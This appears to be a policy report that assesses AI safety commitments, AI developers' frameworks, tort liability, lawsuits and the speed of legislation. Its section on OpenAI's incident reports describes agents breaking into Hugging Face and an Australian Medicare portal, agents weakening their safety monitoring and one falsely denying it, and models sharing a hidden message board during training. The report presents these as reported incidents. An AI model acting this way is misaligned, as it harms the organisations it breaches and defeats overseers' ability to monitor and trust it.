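| Choice of outside reviewers | No such review | Anthropic, after consulting its board and trust | The trust must approve the choice |

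The trust in the last row is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. The revisions after February strengthened some safeguards and weakened others. They made outside review more independent by giving the trust more power, but they let fewer employees check the full reports. The new weapons threshold extends to weapons less damaging than those version 3.0 covered, but it also describes more precisely what a model must be able to do to meet it.

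Anthropic has two remaining duties to delay, both for highly capable models, roughly those that could greatly speed up AI research. The first applies when Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor is close behind. The second applies when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the catastrophic risks. Anthropic must then match their safeguards before it continues. Neither duty applies when several developers are close together and one of them is careless or secretive, which is when keeping a promise to pause would put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage.

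OpenAI's conditional promise has the opposite default from Anthropic's. OpenAI keeps its safeguards unless it can show that a rival's conduct justifies a change, whereas Anthropic has no duty to delay unless it finds evidence about its rivals. If the companies are unsure what their rivals are doing, OpenAI's clause therefore favours caution, while Anthropic's favours continued development. OpenAI's framework isn't necessarily stricter overall, because the two companies also require different safeguards.

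Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened the case for asking others to act. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some safeguards for future models might be impossible for one company alone. As an example, Anthropic cited a report by the think tank RAND, which called security against the most capable government hackers "currently not possible".

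In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic also cited "heightened competition", so it partly accepts the explanation its critics would give. Anthropic argues in its policy that if careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace and the world could be less safe. But it admits that this situation "has not yet arisen", which means it withdrew the promise before having to choose between keeping it and falling behind.

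California's law may also have influenced the rewrite. Less than two months earlier, it had begun to penalise developers for breaking their own frameworks, which made it riskier to leave an ambitious promise in one. However, Anthropic did not give legal risk as a reason, and it describes its compliance with the law in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework.

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders saw the rewrite as a broken commitment, and that some concluded no developer's safety promises were worth anything. Anthropic defends the change by saying it always described the policy as a living document. That defence applies to revisions in general, but Anthropic concedes in the new text that the old promise applied "without regard to" what other developers did, so people who relied on that promise had read it correctly.

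The softer commitments that replaced it may have had some effect, since Anthropic has met one early. In February 2026, it set a goal for its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons: by January 2027, it would find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with its bounty programmes on biological weapons. Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself, and meeting the goal did not require it to hold back a product.

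### Anthropic's training delay

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on "what we expect from future models". A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The statements are compatible because the earlier one was about a single model and the later one was about the company's overall progress.

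On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

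The delay required sacrifices from Anthropic. The company moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). It also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that six weeks is "very substantial" when leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

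That closeness also suggests that Anthropic's policy did not require the delay. When Anthropic is in the lead, the policy requires a delay only if there is clear evidence that no rival will soon catch up, and Amodei's description of the race makes such evidence unlikely. The delay fits the sentence Anthropic added in April about considering a pause, but that sentence committed the company to so little that it is hard to attribute the decision to it.

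Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presents Anthropic's recent actions as first steps towards legislation that he wants Congress to pass. The actions were partly advocacy, for which a company may accept some losses. He also argues that responsible conduct attracts recruits, and that other companies improve when those recruits explain why they turned them down. If he is right, Anthropic gives up less for safety than it appears to, so the delay is weaker evidence of sacrifice and would be easier to repeat.

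Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading that day, according to Reuters figures cited in Parekh (2026) in *AI*. One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially as the shares had fallen below their $83 offer price the week before.

The six-week delay probably slows AI progress by much less than six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so it can use better methods when training starts in January. The forecasters thought their model slightly underestimated the delay's effect.

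The forecasters expected more from another measure, an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. They estimated that if Anthropic kept doing this as AI took over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculated that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result does not independently confirm the forecasters' estimate.

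These estimates cover only the time gained. Anthropic said it was delaying to make its next model safer and harder to steal, and it could do that even if dangerous capabilities arrived on nearly the same date. Whether it does will depend on what the company changes before January.

Mowshowitz, who writes regularly about AI developers, says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its short-term disadvantage and sometimes does not, and that circumstances sometimes leave it little choice. The withdrawn promise and the training delay, nine months apart, fit that description.

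### OpenAI's incident reports

The White House signers also promised to share information about emerging risks with each other and with governments. This promise became harder for OpenAI to keep in 2026, when its agents began breaking into other organisations' systems, because reporting such an incident risks bad publicity, official investigations and lost customers.

Fortune reported in October that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents by the 16th of that month, most of them from May or June. Some of these disclosures were not entirely voluntary. For example, OpenAI acknowledged its part in the attack on Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had made the attack public, when OpenAI had little to gain by staying silent.

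Two cases OpenAI described on 20 October are better evidence of openness. ABC News reported that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one then falsely denied doing so. Outsiders would have been less likely to discover these incidents because they happened inside OpenAI. The company said the behaviour might be harmless over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation, which did little to improve its reputation.

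An Australian case is evidence that voluntary promises can have little effect. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not learn of it until September. According to Information Age, the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The promise to share information set no deadline, and a delay of up to three months would have left the portal's operators little chance to limit any damage.

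The dates alone don't show whether OpenAI noticed the breach late or reported it late. Late detection is plausible because, according to Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI's models shared what amounted to a message board during months of training, and OpenAI found out about it only after the attack on Hugging Face. A company can't disclose what it hasn't noticed, so the value of a promise to share information depends on the company's monitoring.

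California already required companies to report critical safety incidents, which may also have encouraged OpenAI to publish. But the requirement does not cover every kind of misbehaviour, and companies do not have to publish their reports.

### Signing the EU Code of Practice

Unlike the other promises, the EU code rests on a law that also binds developers who haven't signed the code. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and have a copyright policy. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The code's three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, explain in detail how a developer can meet these duties.

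Signing the code mainly makes compliance easier to prove. A company that does not sign has to show that its own methods are adequate, for instance by comparing them with the code point by point, and should expect more questions from the European Commission. The Commission must also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine, which can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

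By August 2025, the largest developers had made the following choices.

| Chapters signed | Developers | Reasons and objections |
|---|---|---|
| All three | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI | Google signed despite a concern that the rules could slow AI in Europe |
| Safety and security only | xAI | Called the copyright provisions an overreach |
| None | Meta | Said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act |

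Alibaba and DeepSeek also had not signed. xAI's choice is the most informative because it shows which duties the company objected to. It accepted the chapter on catastrophic risks, which many people would expect to be the most demanding, and rejected the one that could restrict its training data.

Signing carried little risk at first. The Commission could not impose fines until August 2026, and it said it would treat signers that had not yet fully implemented the code as acting in good faith.

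The code also addresses the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro by setting a deadline for safety reports. A signer must normally give the Commission a report by the time it puts one of the most powerful models on the EU market. If it needs more time, it can send an interim report and complete the full one within 15 working days. But the public may see only a summary or nothing, so outside researchers will find it harder to score these reports than the voluntary ones.

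The clearest changes so far are in developers' documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models subject to the AI Act, while the company keeps its Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic similarly addresses legal requirements in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which was in place by February 2026. Keeping the documents separate lets a developer revise its voluntary promises without rewriting the text that a regulator checks.

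New documents do not show that the Commission's powers have changed how developers test or release models. It would be better evidence if a developer postponed a European launch to finish its safety report, or repeated a test because the Commission found it inadequate. Four months is a short time for such cases to occur and become public.

### The cases compared

The table places each case on the four levels of effect. There are too few cases to establish causes. Rost (2026) acknowledges the same limit for a comparison of six AI governance arrangements in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*.

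| Case | Adoption | Conformity | Changed conduct | Reduced risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o tests, 2024 | Yes | Yes, though rushed | Unclear | Unclear |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro safety report, 2025 | Yes | Late and disputed | Perhaps, after publicity | No evidence |
| GPT-4.1 without a safety report, 2025 | Yes | Depends on the definition of a frontier model | No sign | No evidence |
| OpenAI's clause on rivals, 2025 | Yes, with a new exception | Depends on how OpenAI uses the clause | No evidence | Could increase risk |
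| Anthropic's third-level safeguards, 2025 | Yes | Yes, after narrowing the standard | Yes, by its own account | Plausible but unmeasured |
| Anthropic's promise to pause, withdrawn 2026 | Yes, until February 2026 | Withdrawn before a costly test | No pause resulted | No evidence |
| Anthropic's training delay, 2026 | No firm promise required it | Fits its policy | Yes, but probably not because of the policy | Two to three days gained; other benefits unknown |
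| OpenAI's incident reports, 2026 | Yes, through a general promise to share information | Partial, with the Australian government informed late | Possible, but victims and the law also applied pressure | Possible, if others learn from the reports |
| EU code, from 2025 | Most large Western developers, xAI in part | Largely visible only to the Commission | New compliance documents | Unknown |

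## How guidance and litigation affect each other

Courts cannot enforce guidance directly, but they may rely on it when deciding whether a company broke some other law. A developer that ignores a safety recommendation might lose a negligence suit partly for that reason, and one that breaks a public promise might face a claim for deception. These risks matter more for AI developers than for banks, because no regulator enforces most of the developers' promises.

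### Guidance as evidence of reasonable care

In a negligence case, the standard of care is the level of caution a court expects of a reasonable firm. Judges and juries rarely know an industry well enough to set that level on their own, so lawyers show them what similar firms do and what standards bodies recommend.

*The T.J. Hooper* (1932) is the leading American case on how far following industry practice protects a company from liability. Two tugs lost their barges in a gale off New Jersey in 1928. Neither tug had a working radio, so the crews missed storm warnings that would have sent them to harbour. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand found the owner liable, reasoning that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device.

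Hand later expressed the idea as a formula, in a 1947 case about another barge. A firm is negligent if it omits a precaution for which

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the accident it would prevent, and L the size of the loss. Suppose a safety test costs $2 million and lowers the chance of a $500 million accident by one percentage point. The test is worth $5 million, so a developer that skipped it could be negligent even if no competitor ran it.

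A plaintiff can use guidance such as NIST's AI framework as evidence that experts knew of a danger and that a precaution was available. A developer that followed the framework can cite it in its own defence, but neither argument is conclusive.

Courts are more cautious about a company's own safety policy. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a customer who had slipped in a shop relied on the company's employee manual. The Indiana Supreme Court held that jurors could consider the manual but could not treat it as the legal standard, because a company may set itself stricter rules than the law requires. The judges thought this approach would encourage good practice. An AI developer that broke its own safety framework could likewise argue that the framework was stricter than the law requires.

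### The tort argument for frontier AI

Tort law lets people who suffer harm sue for compensation, and negligence is its most general form. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that tort law already covers AI developers. Every company owes a duty of reasonable care to the people its activities foreseeably endanger, even if no legislation covers its product. Courts generally treat failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. They usually don't treat compliance with regulations as a complete defence, so developers also have a reason to do more than regulators require.

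Wildeford applies this argument to promises in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*. Once several companies start doing what they promised and experts come to regard it as sound, the practice becomes an industry norm that a plaintiff can use against a company that never promised anything. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) goes further and argues that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force in this way.

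However, the norm can weaken quickly because there are so few frontier developers. Four leading companies have weakened or dropped their pledges to pause development, so a plaintiff could no longer easily call pausing industry custom and would have to argue, as in *The T.J. Hooper*, that the whole industry had lagged.

Van der Merwe and colleagues see tort law as only a supplement to regulation, for several reasons. A victim may never learn that AI played a part in the harm. Most suits settle before a judge explains what reasonable care required. A company can't pay more than it owns, so damages give it little extra reason to avoid a catastrophe that would bankrupt it many times over. The companies most willing to release a risky model may also be those that most underestimate its dangers.

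Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, disagrees that liability should play only a supporting role. He argues that it deals directly with the core problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people without paying for them.

One objection from van der Merwe and colleagues bears directly on guidance. A developer that investigates a danger and records its findings creates evidence that a plaintiff can use later, so a company worried about lawsuits may prefer not to investigate. Ramakrishnan returned to the problem in a 2026 article. In an extract in The ALI Adviser, he calls tort liability "actively perverse" in certain respects, because society relies on these same developers to discover the risks. He still offers a qualified defence of negligence as the main basis of liability for general-purpose models in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial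 Intelligence*. To remedy the perverse effects, he proposes regulation that lets government or independent experts investigate.

### Safe harbours and the NIST framework

A legislature can make the legal value of guidance more certain by passing a safe harbour, which protects a firm from liability if it followed a named standard.

An Ohio law that took effect in November 2018 gives businesses that suffer a data breach a defence against tort claims that their security was inadequate, provided they had a written programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework. The recognised frameworks include NIST's cybersecurity framework, which is separate from its AI framework. The law does not require any business to adopt a framework. When the publisher revises a framework, a business that relies on it has a year to conform to the new version.

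Texas uses NIST's work on AI more narrowly. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, forbids a short list of uses, such as developing a system intended to encourage self-harm. Only the state attorney general can sue under it. A company has a defence if it both discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework.

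The Texas law refers to the most recent version of the profile, so when NIST edits the profile, the legal defence changes without a vote in the state legislature. This keeps the law current, but political instructions to NIST, like those of July 2025, can also affect what protects a company in a state court.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have given companies a similar defence against claims of algorithmic discrimination. Nobody got to use it, because the legislature postponed the Act and then replaced it with a narrower law in May 2026. The new law is due to start in January 2027 and focuses on consumer notices rather than risk management.

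None of these laws protects a frontier developer from a negligence suit after a catastrophe. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a scheme that comes closer. The government would authorise and oversee private bodies, which would certify developers that chose to take part. Certification would protect those developers from tort liability when customers misuse their models. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that such a shield removes the incentive to go beyond the named standard. This is a bigger drawback in AI than in data security, because nobody yet knows which AI safety practices work best.

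### Broken promises as deception

A company can violate consumer-protection law by breaking a promise it had no duty to make. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions.

In 2012 Google agreed to pay $22.5 million after the FTC accused it of misleading users of Apple's Safari browser about whether Google would track them. One charge was that Google had said it followed the voluntary code of the Network Advertising Initiative, an industry association, but had not disclosed how it collected data, as the code required. The FTC could seek a fine because Google was already under a 2011 order not to misrepresent its privacy practices. A company's first deception usually leads only to such an order.

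A promise made to a government is harder to challenge under this law than a statement to customers. If a developer tells the White House that it will test its models, the FTC has to show that the promise was likely to mislead consumers about something they cared about. This is easier if the company repeats the promise in its advertising or on its website.

Investors have found this route harder. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), shareholders sued a health insurer whose Medicare business had broken federal rules so badly that the government stopped it from enrolling new customers. They argued that Cigna had misled them by stressing integrity and compliance in its code of ethics and annual reports. A federal appeals court called the code's statements "a textbook example of puffery", meaning praise so general that no reasonable investor would rely on it.

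Specific statements about safety carry more legal risk than general ones. Massey Energy had published its accident rates and described its safety record as better than the industry's before an explosion at one of its mines killed 29 workers in 2010. Shareholders sued over those statements. A judge let the suit proceed in 2012, and it later settled for $265 million.

Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, so its shareholders could sue over misleading statements about safety. A statement that the company takes safety seriously would probably not support a claim, but a false report of a test result might. Investors sue over losses in share value, which may have little to do with the harm to anyone else.

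### The Dutch case against Shell

Courts outside the United States have relied more heavily on non-binding standards. In 2021, in a case brought by the Dutch environmental group Milieudefensie, a court in The Hague ordered Shell to cut its group-wide net carbon emissions, including those of its suppliers and customers, by 45 per cent from 2019 levels by 2030.

No statute set that figure. Dutch law requires people and companies to observe an unwritten standard of care, and the judges had to decide what that standard required of an oil company. They relied partly on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which companies should avoid harming human rights and address harms they contribute to. The judges acknowledged that the principles were not binding, but used them because governments and companies had widely endorsed them. They said it made no difference whether Shell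 itself had endorsed them.

In November 2024 an appeals court cancelled the order but kept much of the reasoning.

| Question | 2021 court | 2024 appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Does Shell have a duty of care to limit its emissions? | Yes | Yes |
| Can non-binding standards help define that duty? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the duty require a 45 per cent cut by 2030? | Yes | No, because scientists had not agreed on a figure for a single company |
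| Should a court order cuts in Shell's own emissions? | Yes | No, because Shell was already on course to make them |
| Should a court order cuts in customers' emissions? | Yes, as a duty of best efforts | No, because other companies could sell the same fuel |

The last reason is a version of migration, like the shift of leveraged lending from banks to nonbanks.

Shell's voluntary emissions target for its own operations helped the company on appeal, because the judges saw no need to order cuts it already planned to make. Milieudefensie took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court in 2025.

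A similar suit against an AI developer would face the same difficulty in setting a numerical limit. A court might accept that international commitments require developers to test for dangerous capabilities, but find no agreement on how much risk is too much.

### Challenges to guidance itself

Companies can also challenge guidance in court. In the United States, they usually argue that the document is in effect a binding rule. In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), power companies challenged guidance on how factories and power plants should monitor their emissions. The EPA had included a standard disclaimer that the document was not binding, but a federal appeals court found that officials treated it as binding and set it aside. The GAO gave opponents of the leveraged lending guidance a similar argument without a court case.

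The Pacific Legal Foundation, which campaigns against government regulation, makes the general case in Caruso (2026), *How agencies make law without making law*. The paper's main example is Flowline Alaska, a family business that bought 455 acres for storing pipes. The Army Corps of Engineers relied on a guidance document to treat 200 acres of permafrost on the site as protected under the Clean Water Act. The owner lost at every level, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2019.

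Caruso also reports that federal agencies listed about 73,000 guidance documents in 2020 and 107,000 in 2022. Some of that growth may come from better lists rather than more guidance. Parrillo's interviews support the complaint about pressure, but not the suspicion of bad faith.

The Constitution also limits guidance that aims at speech. In 2018, after a school shooting in Parkland, Florida, the head of New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, wrote to banks and insurers urging them to consider the reputational risk of dealing with gun-rights groups such as the National Rifle Association (NRA). The NRA alleged that she had also privately offered an insurer leniency over unrelated violations if it cut ties with the group. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that these allegations, if true, described unconstitutional coercion. Officials may criticise a group and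 try to persuade others to avoid it, but may not use their regulatory power to punish its speech through third parties. In 2025 an appeals court decided that Vullo was immune from damages.

The ruling does not affect most safety guidance. A government letter asking developers to test whether a model can help make a weapon seems safe from legal challenge. A letter pressing them to suppress certain political answers would be much more vulnerable to one, especially if the sender could also investigate the company.

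### Lawsuits against AI developers

The suits against AI companies fall into two groups. Families have sued over deaths and injuries, mostly alleging negligence and defective products, and states have sued over what companies told the public.

| Suit | Filed | Main claims | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | October 2024 | Negligence, defective product | Settled |
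| *Raine v. OpenAI* | August 2025 | Wrongful death, defective product, negligence | Pending with other ChatGPT cases |
| *Lyons v. OpenAI* | December 2025 | Wrongful death, defective product, negligence | Pending separately in federal court |
| Florida | June 2026 | Deception | Back in state court |
| Eight other states | October 2026 | Deception, misuse of children's data | Recently filed |
| California | November 2026 | Unfair competition, public nuisance | Recently filed |

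Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose users chat with fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed and allowed her to treat the app as a product. The parties then settled, so the court never decided what care the company owed. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Character.AI entered bankruptcy in October 2026, citing legal difficulties among its reasons. Anyone who now won damages from the company might struggle to collect them.

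The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who also died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and had not caused his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). If a court agrees that ChatGPT did not cause his death, it can decide the case without ruling on the standard of care.

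On 3 February 2026 a judge grouped the Raine case with 11 others, over the objection of Adam's father, and paused them all until a trial judge took charge (Superior Court of California, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). In October, lawyers for other families still expected to add new cases to the group. In April a federal judge refused to halt *Lyons* in favour of a related state case (Daily Journal, 2026), so he may address the same questions sooner.

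The Raine family's lawsuit against OpenAI cites the company's published rules for how its models should behave. The amended complaint of October 2025 alleges that the 2022 rules required ChatGPT to refuse conversations about self-harm, and that a 2024 revision required it to stay in the conversation and encourage the user to seek help. The family presents the revision as a deliberate weakening of safeguards. OpenAI could answer that the later rule was better for people in distress.

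The states rely more on promises. In 2023 OpenAI said it would devote 20 per cent of its computing power over four years to controlling AI more capable than people. Florida alleges that the company gave this work only 1 to 2 per cent, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. The eight states that sued in October also cite the unfulfilled pledge, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. These states share lawyers, and their complaints share much of the same text, so the complaints are not eight independent judgements that the claim is sound. But different state courts will hear the suits and may rule differently.

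California sued OpenAI in November over the attack on Hugging Face. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attorney general's office alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models under strict control and constant oversight, while it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The state also cites nearly a decade of OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks as evidence that the company could have foreseen the attack.

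The case resembles a scenario that van der Merwe and colleagues had imagined two years earlier, in which a computer worm escapes from a developer's test environment. But California's complaint relies on a general law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers the community, rather than on negligence. The state therefore doesn't need to find an injured customer.

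Foreseeability will also be a central issue in a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

### Why liability can produce fewer promises

Liability should give a company a reason to keep a promise it has made, but also a reason not to make one. Which effect is stronger depends on how much the promise is worth to the company.

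Suppose a developer can make a specific promise or a vague one, and that only the specific promise can lead to a successful suit. The specific promise brings extra goodwill worth g. There is a probability m that keeping it will one day become costly. The developer must then either pay c to keep it or break it and face an expected legal cost of L. It keeps the promise if L is greater than c, and makes the promise in the first place only if

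g > m × min(c, L)

With invented figures in millions of dollars, let m be 0.2 and c be 15.

| | Weak liability (L = 5) | Strong liability (L = 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Promise worth 4 | Makes it, breaks it when costly | Makes it and keeps it |
| Promise worth 2 | Makes it, breaks it when costly | Writes something vague |

Stronger liability improves conduct in the top row. In the bottom row, it only leads the company to drop a promise it would have broken anyway. The public loses little if nobody relied on that promise, but it does lose a standard that researchers could have used to assess the company.

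### Evidence that liability makes firms follow guidance

The best evidence that professionals respond to the standard of care comes from medicine. Some American states once judged doctors in malpractice cases by local customs and later switched to national standards. Michael Frakes (2013), in *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior*, found that the switch closed 30 to 50 per cent of the gap between a state's use of various treatments and the national rate.

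AI developers have had almost no judgments from which to learn what courts expect, whereas doctors have had decades of malpractice suits. *Garcia* was settled without a judgment.

Lawsuits seem to have sped up some changes at AI companies. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) noted that on the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve, including easier access to emergency services. Character.AI stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025, while it was facing several suits. Regulators and journalists were also pressing both companies at the time, so the suits may not be the only cause. Neither change clearly followed a guidance document, so these cases are evidence that companies respond to lawsuits, but not that lawsuits make them follow guidance.

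### Evidence that fear of liability makes firms promise less

Nike is a clear example of a company disclosing less after a lawsuit. An activist, Marc Kasky, accused it of making false statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories. In 2002 the California Supreme Court allowed the suit to proceed under laws against false advertising. Nike then withheld its corporate responsibility report for that year, citing the ruling as a reason. It settled in 2003 and published its next report in 2005. Nike was also trying to persuade the US Supreme Court that the ruling would silence companies, so it had some incentive to show that effect.

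Studies of financial disclosure cover many more companies. In 1995 Congress gave listed companies more protection from suits over forecasts that turned out to be wrong. Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001) found that technology companies issued more forecasts in the following year, and that the increase was larger among those that had faced the greatest risk of a suit. Rogers and Van Buskirk (2009) examined more than 800 shareholder suits over disclosure and found that the sued companies tended to provide less information afterwards. Safety promises carry a similar legal risk, since they are also statements about the future that plaintiffs may later quote.

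For AI developers, the evidence is mostly circumstantial. The timing is suggestive in Anthropic's case, but the company gave other reasons for withdrawing its promise to pause. OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of its computing power, a figure precise enough for a court to check, and nine states have now used that pledge against the company. Other developers have an obvious reason to avoid such figures, but it is too early to tell whether they are doing so.

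The dispute between OpenAI and California may be an early example of the reluctance to disclose that van der Merwe and colleagues predicted. The California Attorney General's Office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but has refused to give details of all the incidents. OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October, though the two figures may count different things. A company under investigation also has ordinary reasons to say little. Still, the states that sued in October had already quoted OpenAI's published admissions in their complaints, so the company knew that plaintiffs could use further disclosures against it.

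## How fast guidance works compared with legislation

White House officials met the heads of four AI companies on 4 May 2023, and by 21 July seven companies had signed the first voluntary commitments. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to final text. These dates suggest that guidance is much faster to produce than legislation, but they don't show how long companies took to act on either.

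The full delay has five stages. Drafting is the time officials need to write the text. Agreement is the time it takes to win over every company, agency or member of parliament who can block it. Uptake comes when companies endorse the guidance, or when a law starts to apply to them. Changed conduct may follow much later or not at all. Revision is the time it takes to update the text after the technology changes.

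The stages can overlap. In 2006, for example, some banks slowed their construction lending while the guidance on commercial property was still a draft.

### The dates compared

| Guidance | Drafting and agreement | Uptake | First sign of changed conduct | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | May to July 2023 (under 3 months) | 7 companies at once, 16 by July 2024 | Unclear | New wording for the second group, after less than 2 months |
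| Seoul commitments | Announced in May 2024 | 16 companies at once | Five new safety frameworks in February 2025, after almost 9 months | Each company revises its own framework |
| NIST AI framework | January 2021 to January 2023 (almost 25 months) | No register of users | Unknown | Supplement on generative AI in July 2024; wider revision under way |
| EU Code of Practice | September 2024 to July 2025 (over 9 months) | Most large Western developers by August 2025 | New compliance documents by early 2026 | Review at least every two years |

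| Law | Proposal | Final text | Starts to apply | Changes so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | June 2024 (38 months) | General-purpose models: August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Most rules for high-risk uses postponed in July 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 (under 9 months) | January 2026 | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 (over 9 months) | January 2027 | Amended in March 2026 |
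| Illinois's SB 315 | House vote in May 2026 | July 2026 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | None |

The clearest advantage of guidance over legislation is how quickly companies sign up to it. Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments on the day they were announced, while the RAISE Act will start to apply 22 months after legislators introduced it. But companies can sign quickly partly because they don't have to do anything else that day.

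Guidance can take as long to draft and agree on as legislation, or longer. In January 2021, Congress gave NIST two years to write its AI Risk Management Framework. The agency took almost 25 months, nearly three times as long as California took to enact SB 53.

The hardest stage to put a date on is the change in what developers do. Wang and colleagues scored the companies that signed the White House commitments only once, so the scores cannot show when any of them began doing something new. It is also too early to date any effect of SB 53. California's first annual summary of the safety incidents that developers report is not due until January 2027, and it will not name the companies.

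### Slow guidance and fast laws

Banks cut back on leveraged lending only after almost 20 months and a second document from their regulators. The United States still had no final Basel III rule nine years after the international agreement.

In the EU, late guidance delayed a law. The AI Act sets broad duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as choosing whom to hire, and leaves the details to technical standards. Companies do not have to follow these standards, but doing so is the easiest way to show they meet the duties. The standards bodies work largely by consensus and had not finished the standards when the duties were about to apply.

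The European Commission therefore proposed a delay in November 2025. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* records that the change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. The delay postponed the duties for uses such as hiring and education by 16 months, to December 2027. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* also cites the missing standards as part of the reason.

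The delay did not affect the duties on general-purpose models, so frontier developers gained little from it. A legislature can act quickly when it wants to. The same regulation banned AI tools that create fake sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and the ban took effect just over four months later.

SB 53 took even less time. According to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a California senator introduced the bill on 7 January 2025, both chambers had passed it by mid-September, and it became law on 29 September. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that the sponsor added the bill's central duty, on safety protocols, in July, a month after a group of experts had recommended more transparency. That duty therefore went from amendment to law in under three months, about as long as the White House took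 to obtain its first commitments.

The same senator had introduced a stronger bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Counting from that first bill, California took almost 20 months to pass a law, rather than nine.

The second bill, SB 53, also required less. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) calls it "much narrower than its predecessor" and lists further cuts made during its passage. Legislators dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million.

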